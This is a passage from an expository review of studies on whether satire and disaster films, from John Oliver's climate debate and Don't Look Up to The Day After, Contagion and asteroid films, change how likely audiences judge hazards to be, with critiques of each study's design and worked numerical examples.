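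Brewer and McKnight found no sign that the clips affected liberals and conservatives differently. But only about 100 participants were conservative, and these were spread over three groups, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Regular viewers of either programme were also no more certain about global warming once the researchers controlled for politics, interest and other viewing. Either the effect of a clip fades or, as Brewer and McKnight suggest, the programmes had said little about the climate in the preceding months.

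### Ridicule of people who deny a hazard

Some satire ridicules people who deny a hazard. In 2014, the comedian John Oliver complained on his programme *Last Week Tonight* that television debates about climate change always had one person on each side. He then staged a "statistically representative" debate in which 97 scientists drowned out three sceptics.

Brewer and McKnight, in *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate* (2017), randomly assigned 288 people with a median age of 21 to watch this segment or one in which Oliver discussed internet regulation. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the climate segment scored higher than the others for belief in human-caused global warming (5.97 compared with 5.64, a standardised effect of 0.24) and for how far they thought most scientists accept it (6.21 compared with 5.63, an effect of 0.44).

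The finding about people's own belief is fragile. Brewer and McKnight excluded 15 of the 138 people who had watched the climate segment because their answers suggested they had not understood Oliver's view. These people also tended to be less convinced of global warming. Excluding people from only one group undermines the fair comparison that random assignment had created. When Brewer and McKnight included them again, the difference in belief was no longer statistically significant, though the finding about scientists' views still held.

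Both groups watched Oliver being funny, so this experiment varied the subject and held the humour roughly constant. It therefore tests whether people believe a comedian's facts. Viewers seem to have absorbed his central fact, the scientific consensus, and those least interested in the environment learned the most. At the lowest level of interest, the estimated rating of scientists' agreement was 5.87 with the climate segment and 4.48 without it. At the highest level, the ratings were 6.43 and 6.32. People with little interest had more to learn, and outside an experiment they are also the people comedy is most likely to reach when a news report would not.

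Brewer and McKnight's analysis suggests that the segment changed people's own beliefs by changing what they thought scientists believe. If so, the jokes delivered the message but were not what made it persuasive. Brewer and McKnight note that earlier researchers had shifted perceptions of the consensus using either plain text or a pie chart.

Ridicule could still put off the people it targets. In *Kimmel on Climate* (2019), Skurka, Niederdeppe and Nabi tested the effects of humour and indignation separately on young American adults, using a segment on climate change from the American late-night programme *Jimmy Kimmel Live!* They edited the segment to include or leave out the humour and the host's indignation independently, and added a control group. This is closer to a fair test than anything else in research on comedy and climate change, because the versions had the same host and subject.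 The segment could affect perceived risk under some conditions, but leaving out the humour helped to close the gap in perceived risk between Republicans and Democrats.

Audiences tend not to enjoy jokes about people they like, which could explain why humour kept the two parties divided. It would also explain why the nature parodies, which did not mock anyone's politics, strengthened belief in climate change among Republicans by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect on Democrats was smaller and not significant, though the effects on the two parties did not differ reliably. This explanation does not account for the lack of response among independents. Oliver's segment had similar effects across party lines even though it ridiculed sceptics, but that sample leaned towards Democrats and independents. Ridicule seems more likely to fail to persuade its targets than to drive them further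 away, but neither claim has strong support.

Timing may matter too. Brewer and McKnight questioned viewers immediately after Oliver's segment, while they still knew that the information had come from a comedian. Humour could plausibly have a sleeper effect, since viewers might remember the 97 scientists long after forgetting that they were part of a comedy sketch. To test this, researchers would have to question the same people again some weeks later and compare them with people who had learned the same facts from a plain report.

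### A comet that stands for climate change

The best-known recent satire about a catastrophe is *Don't Look Up*, which Netflix released in December 2021. Two astronomers discover a comet that is almost certain to destroy the Earth. The president plays down the danger and then decides to mine the comet, television presenters keep the conversation light, and much of the public refuses to believe in the comet. DW's *'Don't Look Up'* (2022) called the film a thinly veiled parable of the climate crisis and reported that it was already the second-most-watched original film in Netflix's history.

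Merry and Payne, in *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, used a nationally representative survey of 2,045 Americans from April and May 2022. They compared viewers with non-viewers on concern about climate change, motivation to act and support for climate policies. Among both Democrats and Republicans, viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the film held stronger pro-environmental attitudes than other viewers.

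The survey can't show that the film caused these attitudes, because people who already cared about the climate had more reason to watch a film widely described as a climate parable. Comparing viewers only with other viewers avoids that problem, but people who already agreed with the film may have found it more gripping. Green and Brock faced the same problem with their murder story. Some viewers were also surveyed as late as five months after watching, and by then their attitudes could have affected their memories of how absorbed they had been.

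A survey by the climate campaign group Potential Energy seems to give a conflicting result for Republicans. Marshall and Lu, in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, report from more than 2,700 responses that support for immediate government action on the climate rose by 1% among Democrats who watched the film and by 9% among independents, but fell by 15% among Republicans. They attribute these changes to the film. A national survey can support that claim only if it accounted for self-selection, for example by questioning the same people before they watched, so the 15% drop is weak evidence that the film backfired.

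Both findings about Republicans could be true. Suppose 45% of Republicans who did not see the film support climate action. Of 100 who did see it, 30 were absorbed, and 60% of them support action, while only 30% of the other 70 do. Absorbed Republicans are then twice as likely to support action as other Republican viewers, but only 39% of all Republican viewers support it, compared with 45% of non-viewers.

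People who work on climate communication expected the film to divide audiences. George Marshall, founder of the British organisation Climate Outreach, told DW that a comet lets people think about climate change without triggering their existing assumptions about it. But he also thought that mocking a president who resembles Donald Trump would alienate some viewers. On this view, the film loses part of the benefit of using a comet because its politics are so easy to recognise.

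The film's bleakness is another complication. Mede (2022), in *Science communication in the face of skepticism, populism, and ignorance*, argues that the film may lead viewers to believe that nothing works against science denial, because everything the astronomers try fails. A viewer who believed this might judge a climate catastrophe more probable and therefore see less point in campaigning. Merry and Payne's measures of motivation and policy support would then fall while the probability judgment rose.

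Both surveys were about climate change, so they don't show whether the film made people think that a comet or asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth. The film also shouldn't have taught viewers much about how often impacts happen, because its comet stands for a hazard that scientists are already sure about. In the story, they are 99.78% certain of the collision. A viewer who understands the comparison has no reason to treat the story as information about real comets, although the images might still make an impact easier to imagine.

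The film could more reasonably affect what people expect governments to do about a comet:

P(a comet hits) = P(one is on course) × P(nobody stops it, given that one is on course)

Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a large comet will be on course for the Earth this century, and a 20% chance that governments would fail to stop it. His estimated probability of a collision is then 1 in 50,000. If a satirical film persuades him that the chance of failure is 60%, his estimate triples to 3 in 50,000, although his view of the astronomy has not changed. Researchers who asked him only how likely a collision is would see the increase, but they would not know whether he had changed his mind about comets or about governments.

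## Publicity that reaches people who never watch: The Day After

Comparing viewers with non-viewers, as Merry and Payne did for *Don't Look Up*, can miss a film's effect on people who never watch it. They may read about it, hear colleagues argue over it or see a politician respond to it on the news, and any of these could change how likely or how bad they think the hazard is.

The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, on 20 November 1983. It follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, as Soviet missiles destroy nearby Kansas City and radiation sickness kills many of the survivors. About 100 million people watched. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes weeks of press coverage and political argument before the broadcast. Forecasts had ranged from 30 to 80 million viewers, and Overpeck thinks the controversy helped to make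 the actual audience so much larger.

### How a hazard grows or shrinks in the retelling

In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the theory of social amplification of risk, which holds that institutions and media make a hazard seem larger or smaller as they pass on information about it. In *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, Lytle and Karl (2020) explain that people with no personal experience of a risk look to the media and to other people for information. Journalists, officials and scientists can therefore influence how large the risk seems.

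In 1983, campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the growth of nuclear arsenals, organised vigils and viewing parties for *The Day After*. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group that took part in the campaign, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Conservative commentators called the film propaganda and defended deterrence, the policy of threatening retaliation to discourage a nuclear attack.

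The White House also prepared a response. In a memo headed *The Day After*, Hopkins (1983), who directed its Office of Policy Information, proposed that President Reagan give a five-minute televised speech just before the film. He warned that speaking earlier in the week might enlarge the film's audience. In the draft speech, Reagan would call nuclear war horrifying but say that a powerful deterrent would show the Soviet Union that attacking was not worth the risk. In a draft newspaper article, Hopkins advised supporters of a strong defence to admit that nuclear war was possible but describe it as "extremely unlikely".

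George Shultz, the secretary of state, made a similar case on ABC straight after the film. He said the United States had nuclear weapons only to make sure that nobody used them. Reagan, whom the film had left "greatly depressed", defended the same policy two days later. Someone who believed both the film and these replies could have concluded that nuclear war would be worse than they had imagined, but also less probable.

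The theory allows for both amplification and attenuation, so it fits almost any result. A rise in probability judgments would count as amplification, a fall would count as attenuation, and no change could mean that the two had cancelled out. The theory is a good reason to survey non-viewers, but it doesn't predict what researchers will find.

Lytle and Karl used it to predict more specifically that people who use more news media will think a nuclear attack more likely. In 2018, they asked two samples of Americans, of 2,050 and 1,479 people, how likely they were to be affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetime. The average answers were 43.7 and 44.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, they estimated that people who got news from television, radio, newspapers and the internet every day would answer about 27 points higher in the first survey,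 and 29 in the second, than people who used none of these sources.

This fits the prediction, but people who already fear an attack may follow more news because they are afraid. Lytle and Karl also found that, with media use held constant, people who said they followed current events closely gave answers 6 or 7 points lower than people who hardly followed them. So more coverage may not raise everyone's estimate, and the effect could depend on whether people take in the details or only notice that the subject keeps coming up.

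### What changed in 1983

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports a survey that asked households about nuclear war two weeks before *The Day After* aired and questioned the same people again afterward. Many of the changes appeared across the whole sample, not only among viewers. Respondents rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower than before, had less desire to survive one and felt less able to help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the controversy around the film contributed to its impact.

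Schofield and Pavelchak also list estimates of the probability of nuclear war among the things that changed, but their abstract doesn't give the direction or size of the change. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the early research on the film, including conference papers by Schofield and Pavelchak, and reported instead that the film had essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was, or on their sense that they could influence events. Fiske is unlikely to have overlooked Schofield and Pavelchak's results, since both commented on a draft of the review. One survey may have detected a change that the other studies did not, or Schofield and Pavelchak may have analysed their data differently for the later article.

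Other surveys provide little evidence of a rise. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, some people before the film and others after it. They concluded that the film did not transform views of nuclear war. The one surprising change helped Reagan, which they interpreted as people rallying behind their leader. Overpeck cites a poll, reported in *Time*, in which more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching, and more thought nuclear war was unlikely. Official reassurance could explain both results. Overpeck gives no figures, so the poll is weak evidence that people judged nuclear war less likely after the film.

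*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) compares American opinion polls from the 1980s. On average, about 40% of respondents in 1982 considered nuclear war likely or inevitable, and the share was slightly lower in 1983. Powell found no sign of a rise in the last months of that year. However, these averages combine questions about war in "the next few years", war in the next five to ten years, and whether war was inevitable. Pollsters asked only seven such questions in 1983, four of them in November or later, so differences in wording could easily hide a moderate change.

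The figures for concern are easier to compare because one polling firm repeated the same question. The share of people who worried "a lot" about nuclear war was 51% in June 1983. It rose to 59% in late September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and was 60% in early December, after the film. Eight points of the nine-point rise came before the broadcast and most of the publicity, so comparing only the June and December polls might lead us to credit the film with too much of it.

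Even the small change between September and December is hard to interpret. Worry caused by the airliner may have been fading while worry caused by the film grew, leaving the total almost unchanged. But the fall and the rise would have had to be nearly equal, so a large effect from the film seems unlikely.

These results don't fit well with Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion, made ten years earlier, that a vivid film about an accidental nuclear war makes such a war seem more likely. *The Day After* was vivid, and few films have reached so many people. One reason for the weak effect may be that it focuses on what happens after the missiles land rather than on the many ways a war could begin. Fiske describes research by Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, and by Stuart Oskamp and colleagues, in which people became more pessimistic about medical care, food supplies, their own survival and the chances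 of rebuilding the country. These are judgments about how bad a nuclear war would be, which is what the film depicts.

Fiske reports that viewers and non-viewers alike also thought about nuclear war more often, and that this faded within several weeks. Feldman and Sigelman found that people spent more time thinking about the subject if they had read newspaper articles about it or discussed it with others. This suggests that publicity had its own effect, although people already preoccupied with nuclear war had more reason to read and talk about it.

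Fiske argues that thinking more about an issue tends to push people's responses further in the direction they already leaned. If that applies to probability judgments, a group's average could stay the same even if its members' estimates changed considerably. Suppose half of a group puts the chance of nuclear war at 20% and the other half at 60%. After weeks of argument about the film, the first half says 10% and the second says 70%. The average is still 40%, and half the group still thinks war is more likely than not, although everyone has moved by 10 percentage points.

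Publicity may move non-viewers in the opposite direction from viewers. Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, gave questionnaires to 63 undergraduates before and after they saw the film, and to 316 students who had not seen it. The viewers generally felt more negative about nuclear weapons after the film. The non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare, but the viewers did not. Steyaert suggests that discussion of the film led non-viewers to think more about nuclear war, without the grim images that viewers had in mind.

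This explanation is plausible but untested, and Steyaert acknowledges that most other studies of the film did not find the same pattern. Students who skipped the most talked-about programme of the season may also have differed from viewers to begin with. The result concerns attitudes, so it doesn't show whether either group thought a war more likely.

### Separating the film from the publicity and the news

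If non-viewers change too, neither of the simplest ways of measuring a film's effect gives the right answer. Suppose that publicity and unrelated news affect everyone equally, and that watching the film has a further effect. Then:

change in viewers = effect of watching + effect of publicity + effect of other news

change in non-viewers = effect of publicity + effect of other news

Suppose that watching the film raises a person's estimate of the probability of nuclear war by 2 percentage points, while publicity raises everyone's estimate by 4 and an unrelated international crisis raises everyone's by 3. Viewers' estimates then rise by 9 points and non-viewers' by 7. The film and its publicity together raised viewers' estimates by 6 points, but a comparison of the two groups shows a difference of only 2 because the publicity also affected non-viewers. A survey of viewers before and after the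 film shows a rise of 9 points, which includes the effect of the crisis.

The first method can also give too high a figure. If publicity reassures non-viewers and lowers their estimates by 4 points, while viewers' estimates rise by 2, the gap between the groups will be 6 points, three times the change in viewers. Steyaert's results, if reliable, follow this pattern.

Publicity may also affect viewers differently from non-viewers because it prepares them for the film. Fiske cites an experiment by Baumann and colleagues suggesting that *The Day After* upset people more because they expected it to, though Schofield and Pavelchak's early results cast doubt on this. If publicity does work this way, researchers can't neatly divide the total effect between watching and coverage, because each changes the effect of the other.

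Crossen and colleagues surveyed people before and after the film, only a few hours apart, which largely kept unrelated news from affecting the comparison. But the people surveyed beforehand had already been exposed to weeks of publicity, so any effect it had on them was part of the baseline. This design can show what the broadcast added that evening, but it misses most of the controversy's effect.

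Schofield and Pavelchak started earlier, so they could capture the last two weeks of publicity. This was still rather late, since *The New York Times* had reported on the debate over the film in early October. An even earlier start would have brought in more unrelated events. On 30 October, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned readers of *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers nationwide, that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet. The film also came just before the United States was due to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe, which could have made war seem more likely to people who had never heard of *The Day After*.

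Researchers could address some of these problems by surveying the same people several times, beginning before the publicity. If people's estimates jumped in the week of an international crisis and stayed level during the arguments about the film, the crisis would be the likelier cause. Researchers could also ask people in advance whether they plan to watch, as Miller and Quarles (1984) did in Knoxville, Tennessee, before *The Day After*. Some people who plan to watch will miss the film because of a late shift or a broken television. These people are a better comparison group for viewers than people who never wanted to see it, although they will have followed much of the same publicity as the viewers.

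To measure the effect of the publicity, researchers would need people who had followed the same world news but hadn't heard about the film. They might find them in an allied country where no broadcaster had yet announced it. If estimates rose by 7 points among American non-viewers and by 3 points in that country, publicity could plausibly explain the other 4. But the comparison would work only if the news had the same effect in both countries, which is doubtful if the allied country is about to receive the missiles.

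## Learning facts from films: pandemics and asteroids

Some films contain information that bears on a hazard's probability, such as how a virus spreads or how much warning a volcano gives, whereas *The Day After* contained little about how likely a nuclear war was. Viewers who learn something true from a film have good reason to change their estimates, but false information may change those estimates just as much.

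Suppose a man thinks 100 animal viruses will infect people over the next decade, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. If the viruses are independent, the probability of at least one pandemic is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A film then teaches him that viruses mutate. He decides that each could turn into something that spreads easily, and raises its chance of starting a pandemic to 1 in 500. His estimate for the decade should rise to 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%.

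Few people would work this out. The man might remember for years that viruses mutate, and answer a quiz question about it correctly, but never connect it with how likely a pandemic is. He might also learn from the same film that scientists can produce a vaccine, which could lower his estimate of how bad a pandemic would be. To find out whether a film's facts changed a probability judgment, researchers therefore have to test people's knowledge and also ask them for the probability.

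### What viewers of *Contagion* knew

Steven Soderbergh's *Contagion* (2011) follows a virus that kills within days, while scientists and officials try to contain it and introduce a vaccine. W. Ian Lipkin, who advised on the film, had gone to Beijing during the 2003 SARS outbreak and wrote that some scenes reflected the deserted streets and shortages he remembered.

In *Going Viral*, Blakley and Shin tried to measure how the film had affected its viewers' knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. They worked at the Norman Lear Center, which studies entertainment at the University of Southern California. They surveyed 1,007 people online from April to September 2014, more than two years after the film's release, so the survey could detect lasting effects.

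The researchers estimated each person's chance of having seen *Contagion* from characteristics such as sex, news habits and reasons for watching films about social issues. They then paired viewers with non-viewers who had been about equally likely to see it, which gave them 163 pairs. Two people can have the same chance for different reasons, so the method could pair a worried man who follows the news with a calm woman who loves films about social issues.

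| Outcome | Viewers compared with matched non-viewers |
|---|---|
| Knowing that viruses mutate; score in a quiz about pandemics | Higher |
| Familiarity with the US Centers for Disease Control, and attitude to it | No significant difference |
| Importance of equal access to vaccines | No significant difference |
| Importance of funding quarantine centres and vaccine research | Lower |
| Preparing an emergency kit, talking about viruses, washing hands often | More likely |
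| Covering coughs, staying home when ill, not touching the face, getting a flu jab | No significant difference |

About half of these comparisons were statistically significant, far more than chance would produce, but Blakley and Shin do not report how large the differences were.

The result on funding is odd, since the film shows a vaccine halting the epidemic. Blakley and Shin suggest that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa may have influenced the answers. The outbreak became a major news story in the United States during their survey, and 45% of the respondents they asked said it had made them more afraid of a global pandemic. But it was in the news for viewers and non-viewers alike, so it doesn't readily explain a difference between them.

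The matching offers another explanation. Blakley and Shin matched people partly on how worried they were about a pandemic, but people reported this worry in 2014, when the film might already have changed it. Suppose lifelong worriers rate the importance of funding at 9 out of 10, and calmer people rate it at 8. The film makes a calm woman as worried as a lifelong worrier, but she still rates funding at 8. The method pairs her with a lifelong worrier who has not seen the film and rates funding at 9. The film then appears to have lowered her rating by a point, although it had no effect on it.

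This matching used a belief measured after the film, so it could also hide part of the film's effect, including a change in probability judgments. Blakley and Shin report no question about how likely a pandemic was. Worry was the closest thing they measured, but they had used it to form the pairs, so they could not also treat it as an outcome. Conversation posed a similar problem, because they matched on hearing about pandemics from other people and then counted talking to friends and family about viruses as an outcome.

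The respondents were also an unusual group, recruited through the newsletter, websites and social media accounts of Participant Media, which co-financed *Contagion* and makes films intended to bring about social change. All but two of the viewers had seen at least one of the company's other films, and 13% worked in health. Recruiting non-viewers from the same places made the groups more alike, but the study provides little evidence about people who saw the film because Matt Damon was in it. Some viewers may also have known more about viruses before they saw the film, and the study did not pair people by earlier knowledge.

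Participant Media also paid for the study. The Lear Center designed and ran it independently and published the awkward result on funding, so there is no particular sign that the company influenced the findings. Blakley and Shin write that the film "increased knowledge about viruses", but they acknowledge in their notes on method that matching cannot establish causes.

The film probably taught some viewers something. At least 40% said they had learned a lot about how viruses spread, and it would be surprising if all of them were wrong. But the study doesn't show how much they learned, or whether the film changed their view of how likely a pandemic was.

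### A film about antibiotics, with random assignment

In *Seeing an apocalyptic post-antibiotic future lowers antibiotics expectations and requests*, Sirota and Juanchich (2024) avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 378 people in Britain to watch one of two short films. In *Catch*, which the World Health Organization released as part of a 2017 campaign, antibiotics no longer work. An infection has killed a girl's mother and brother, and her father wears a protective suit to bring her food while she is locked in her bedroom. The other film, also set in the near future, is about a woman who recovers data from old devices.

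Participants then imagined having an ear infection that their doctor said was probably viral and would clear up by itself. Antibiotics do not work on viruses. People who had watched *Catch* were less inclined to think they should get antibiotics (by 0.63 standard deviations) and less inclined to ask for them (by 0.52). These effects are large for research on stories, but Sirota and Juanchich measured intentions about an imaginary illness, straight after the film. The participants were also young, on average under 23.

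Viewers may have learned facts from *Catch*. When the researchers asked what in the film had influenced them, many mentioned that people overuse antibiotics and should take them only when necessary. But the film is also sad and frightening, and the control film was not about antibiotics. A leaflet might have worked just as well, as Sirota and Juanchich acknowledge when they call for comparisons with other kinds of message.

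They didn't ask how likely a future without working antibiotics was. As with support for the insurance agency after *The Rainmaker*, viewers' intentions could have changed even if their judgment of its likelihood hadn't, for example because they now felt that their own prescriptions contributed to the problem.

Plausibility seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Sirota and Juanchich describe a 2019 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, that advised against talk of an antibiotic apocalypse because a public focus group had found it hard to believe. Yet *Catch* had a clear effect in early 2018, before COVID-19 made a deadly epidemic easier to believe in. The effect on expectations was 0.74 standard deviations then, 0.81 in early 2021 and 0.41 about a year later, and the differences between these figures could be due to chance. The focus group and the experiment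 involved different people, so we can't say that anyone disbelieved the scenario and still changed their plans because of it.

*Catch* may have made some viewers less willing to take antibiotics even when they need them. Participants also imagined having a bacterial kidney infection, which does require antibiotics. Twelve of the 186 who had watched *Catch* said they would not take the full course, compared with 3 of the 192 who had watched the other film. The numbers are small, and Sirota and Juanchich consider the evidence weak. Still, a viewer could easily go from thinking that antibiotics are overused to thinking that they are bad, much as someone might come away from a pandemic film believing that viruses in general are deadly.

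### Film fans in a real pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers test whether people who had watched fictional disasters coped better with a real one. *Pandemic practice* (Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 310 Americans in April 2020, about a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It tested the idea that frightening stories let people rehearse for danger with little risk. A zombie film, for example, might teach people how others behave in a crisis or how to manage their own fear, even though zombies aren't real.

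Horror fans reported less distress than other people. Fans of zombie, apocalyptic and alien-invasion films also reported less distress, and said they had been better prepared. People who had never seen a film about a pandemic felt less prepared than those who had seen several. These results held after Scrivner and colleagues controlled for age, sex, income and personality. For the comparisons between genres, they also controlled for how much people enjoyed films in general.

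These findings do not show whether films changed how likely people thought a pandemic was. By April 2020 the pandemic had begun, so nobody needed to estimate whether it would. A horror fan who felt calm and ready might have put the chance of a pandemic at 1% the year before, while a distressed neighbour might have put it at 20%. To measure any effect on those estimates, researchers would have needed to collect them before the outbreak. Asking people afterwards what they used to think would not work well, because events tend to seem to have been likely all along once they have happened.

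Preparedness is a poor substitute for judged probability, and it would be in a test of the zombie preparedness campaign too. Participants also rated their own preparedness, a month into the pandemic. Scrivner and colleagues note that their study is correlational. People who are hard to upset may simply enjoy frightening films more.

The pandemic also influenced what people watched. *Contagion* became one of the most streamed films in America in early 2020, nearly a decade after its release. For a dissertation, Scrivner asked 126 people on 22 March 2020 how interested they were in watching pandemic films compared with usual. The average answer was 4.13 on a scale from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more), so the typical person was hardly keener than before. People with more morbid curiosity (an interest in dangerous or gruesome things) were keener. They did not feel more threatened by the virus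 than others, which suggests that taste drew them to the films more than fear did.

Other people were already concerned before they watched. *Catharsis Through Cinema*, an Italian interview study, found that some people who came across films about contagion during the pandemic watched them partly to be better informed. One of them, Francesca, said that some scenes matched what she was living through, and that this was "not the typical science fiction movie". She thought that events around her had made the film seem realistic. A survey that year could therefore have found that viewers of pandemic films thought another pandemic more likely even if they had learned nothing from the films, because real events would have changed their estimates, their choice of film and their willingness to believe it.

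### A hazard with a calculated probability

Nobody knows the true probability of a severe pandemic or a nuclear war in the next decade. If a film raises viewers' estimates from 10% to 20%, researchers can't tell whether the new estimates are more accurate. Asteroids make a better test because astronomers can calculate how often they hit the Earth.

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, did this for asteroids more than 140 metres across, which can devastate a region or more. They simulated 5 million objects with realistic orbits and followed them for 150 years. Three hit the Earth. The chance for each object is therefore

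3 / (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 × 10⁻⁹ per year

They estimated that about 22,800 such objects exist. Multiplying the two figures gives about 9 impacts per 100,000 years, or roughly one every 11,000 years. Over the world average lifetime of 71 years, the probability of at least one impact somewhere on Earth is about 0.6%.

The annual figure is based on only three simulated impacts. It would have been about 6 in 100,000 with two impacts and about 12 in 100,000 with four. Two other recent estimates are close to 4 in 100,000, which gives a lifetime probability of 0.3%. The remaining risk is lower still, because astronomers have already found roughly half of these asteroids and know that none of those has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. But this uncertainty is small compared with the errors people can make, since an answer of 10% is too high on any of these figures.

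With a calculated figure, researchers can judge both the direction and the accuracy of a change. Here are three hypothetical viewers of an asteroid film, whose estimates we can compare with 0.6%:

| Estimate before the film | Estimate after the film | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | Higher and more accurate |
| 2% | 10% | Higher and less accurate |
| 10% | 2% | Lower and more accurate |

The question has to specify the size of the asteroid. In 2013, an object about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people. If that counts as an impact, one has already happened in the lifetime of most people alive today. The question also has to specify whether an impact anywhere counts or only one that harms the respondent, because an asteroid of 140 to 200 metres could fall in the ocean and kill nobody.

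Astronomers can sometimes calculate the probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, which later measurements showed to be about 60 metres across. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that three monitoring systems in the United States and Europe each calculated a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032, and that their figures differed by less than a fifth. The estimate passed 1% in late January and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. Two days later it was below 1%, and further observations soon reduced it to almost zero.

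When an asteroid is going to miss the Earth narrowly, astronomers should expect the estimated chance of a collision to rise and then collapse. Suppose they know only that the asteroid will cross a line 1,000,000 kilometres long that includes the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide. If every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of a collision is about 1.3%. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. The Earth is still on it, so the chance rises to 3.2%. Further observations shorten the line until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance falls to zero.

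When the estimated chance of a collision peaked on 18 February 2025, the asteroid still had a 97% chance of missing. Someone following the news might have taken the rising figures as a sign that a collision was becoming inevitable. Asteroid films can encourage this mistake because many of them, like *Don't Look Up*, are about an object that is almost certain to hit. Researchers could have tested whether people who had seen such films made the mistake more often by comparing their estimates with the published figure.

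### What people believe about asteroids

Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, surveyed nearly 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom in February 2023. They asked respondents how likely an asteroid impact was in their lifetime, with answer options from less than 1% to more than 75%. The researchers considered the lowest option accurate, and more than half of respondents chose a higher one.

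People may be less mistaken than this suggests. If the question did not specify the asteroid's size, someone who remembered Chelyabinsk could reasonably have chosen the highest answer. The scale also had one option below 1% and several above it, which may have led people who had never thought about the subject to assume that a sensible answer lay somewhere in the middle.

Such a scale would miss much of a film's possible effect. A viewer whose estimate rose from 0.01% to 0.9% would think an impact 90 times as likely as before but would tick the same box.

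Melamed and colleagues also asked people to rank five sources of information about asteroids by trustworthiness. Most put scientists first. Those who ranked scientists lower tended to think an impact more likely, and each step down the ranking went with about 14% higher odds of giving a higher answer. One passage in the paper describes a graph as showing the opposite, but the statistical analysis and their conference slides both show the pattern reported here. The association is modest, and much smaller than the one with gender. Men's odds of giving a higher answer were about a third of everyone else's.

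People who trust scientists may have lower estimates because they believe what scientists say about asteroids. Or people who know more science may both trust scientists and know that large impacts are rare. The researchers adjusted for education but not for knowledge of astronomy, so their survey can't separate these explanations.

In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman had 3,000 Americans compare 100 life-threatening risks two at a time. Melamed and colleagues report that respondents ranked an asteroid impact second to last in likelihood. Respondents were good at this sort of judgment, as their ranking of the risks by deaths caused correlated 0.82 with the true figures.

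This need not conflict with the high percentages in the other survey. Someone can correctly say that an asteroid impact is less likely than almost anything else on a list, and then put its probability at 5% because they have no sense of how small a small probability is. A ranking will therefore show an effect of films if they change which risks people consider more likely, but not if they change only the numbers people attach to rare events.

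The low ranking is evidence against a crude version of the availability heuristic, in which a disaster seems likely if everyone can picture it from films. Films may still have an effect, since asteroids might have come last without films about them.

Melamed and colleagues asked respondents how many of eight films and programmes about asteroid impacts they had seen. The number correlated 0.17 with support for spending on planetary defence (finding dangerous asteroids and deflecting them). This accounts for about 3% of the variation in support, and people who like space may both watch more of these films and favour more spending. The researchers collected estimates of likelihood too, but did not report how they related to the number of films seen.

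Support for spending can't substitute for that missing result. In Friedman's survey, terrorism ranked third as a priority for government action but 51st in deadliness. People's priorities depended more on whether they thought the victims deserved protection and whether protecting them was the government's job than on how many people they thought a risk killed.

People may not simply adopt what these films show. In *Armageddon* (1998), a team of oil drillers splits an asteroid with a nuclear bomb. Respondents in Melamed and colleagues' survey preferred missions that would crash a spacecraft into the asteroid, and a nuclear device lowered their support by 0.65 points on a five-point scale. But they had just read a short description of both methods, and many people dislike nuclear weapons regardless of what films they have seen. Only 28% had heard of the mission that had successfully tested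 the spacecraft method five months earlier, so most had not learned much from the news either.

Neither survey varied which films people saw, so neither can show whether asteroid films change probability judgments. In *Preparedness Stakeholder Perception of Near-Earth Object Risk*, Wier and McAleavy say that research on how people perceive this hazard is limited. They plan to interview emergency managers and asteroid experts from spring 2027 and then give the public a questionnaire, but this would not test the effect of films either. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an asteroid film, a plain account of how often impacts happen, or something unrelated. They would also need to ask how likely an impact is for an asteroid of a stated size, and include answer options well below 1%, such as "1 in 10,000".

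### False facts about volcanoes

Films about volcanoes, for example, could mislead audiences about how quickly an eruption develops and what makes it dangerous. The volcanologists who assessed 20 of these films found that many accurately portray the earthquakes, gas and scientific uncertainty that come before an eruption, according to the University of Bristol. But the films squeeze this period into hours or days, when it often lasts weeks or months. They also show bright, fast-moving lava as the main danger. At the steep, cone-shaped volcanoes that filmmakers prefer, the main danger is usually a pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot gas, ash and rock.

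These errors could push a viewer's estimates in different directions. Suppose a woman lives near a volcano and wonders how likely it is to kill her. If she believes that eruptions come within hours of the first tremor, she will overestimate her chance of being trapped. But if she also believes that scientists' instruments can predict eruptions as precisely as they do in the films, she will expect a clear warning and may underestimate that chance. If she expects lava, she might think she could outrun or avoid it, and so be too confident about staying at home. She could believe all of these things and end up with roughly her original estimate, but for different reasons.

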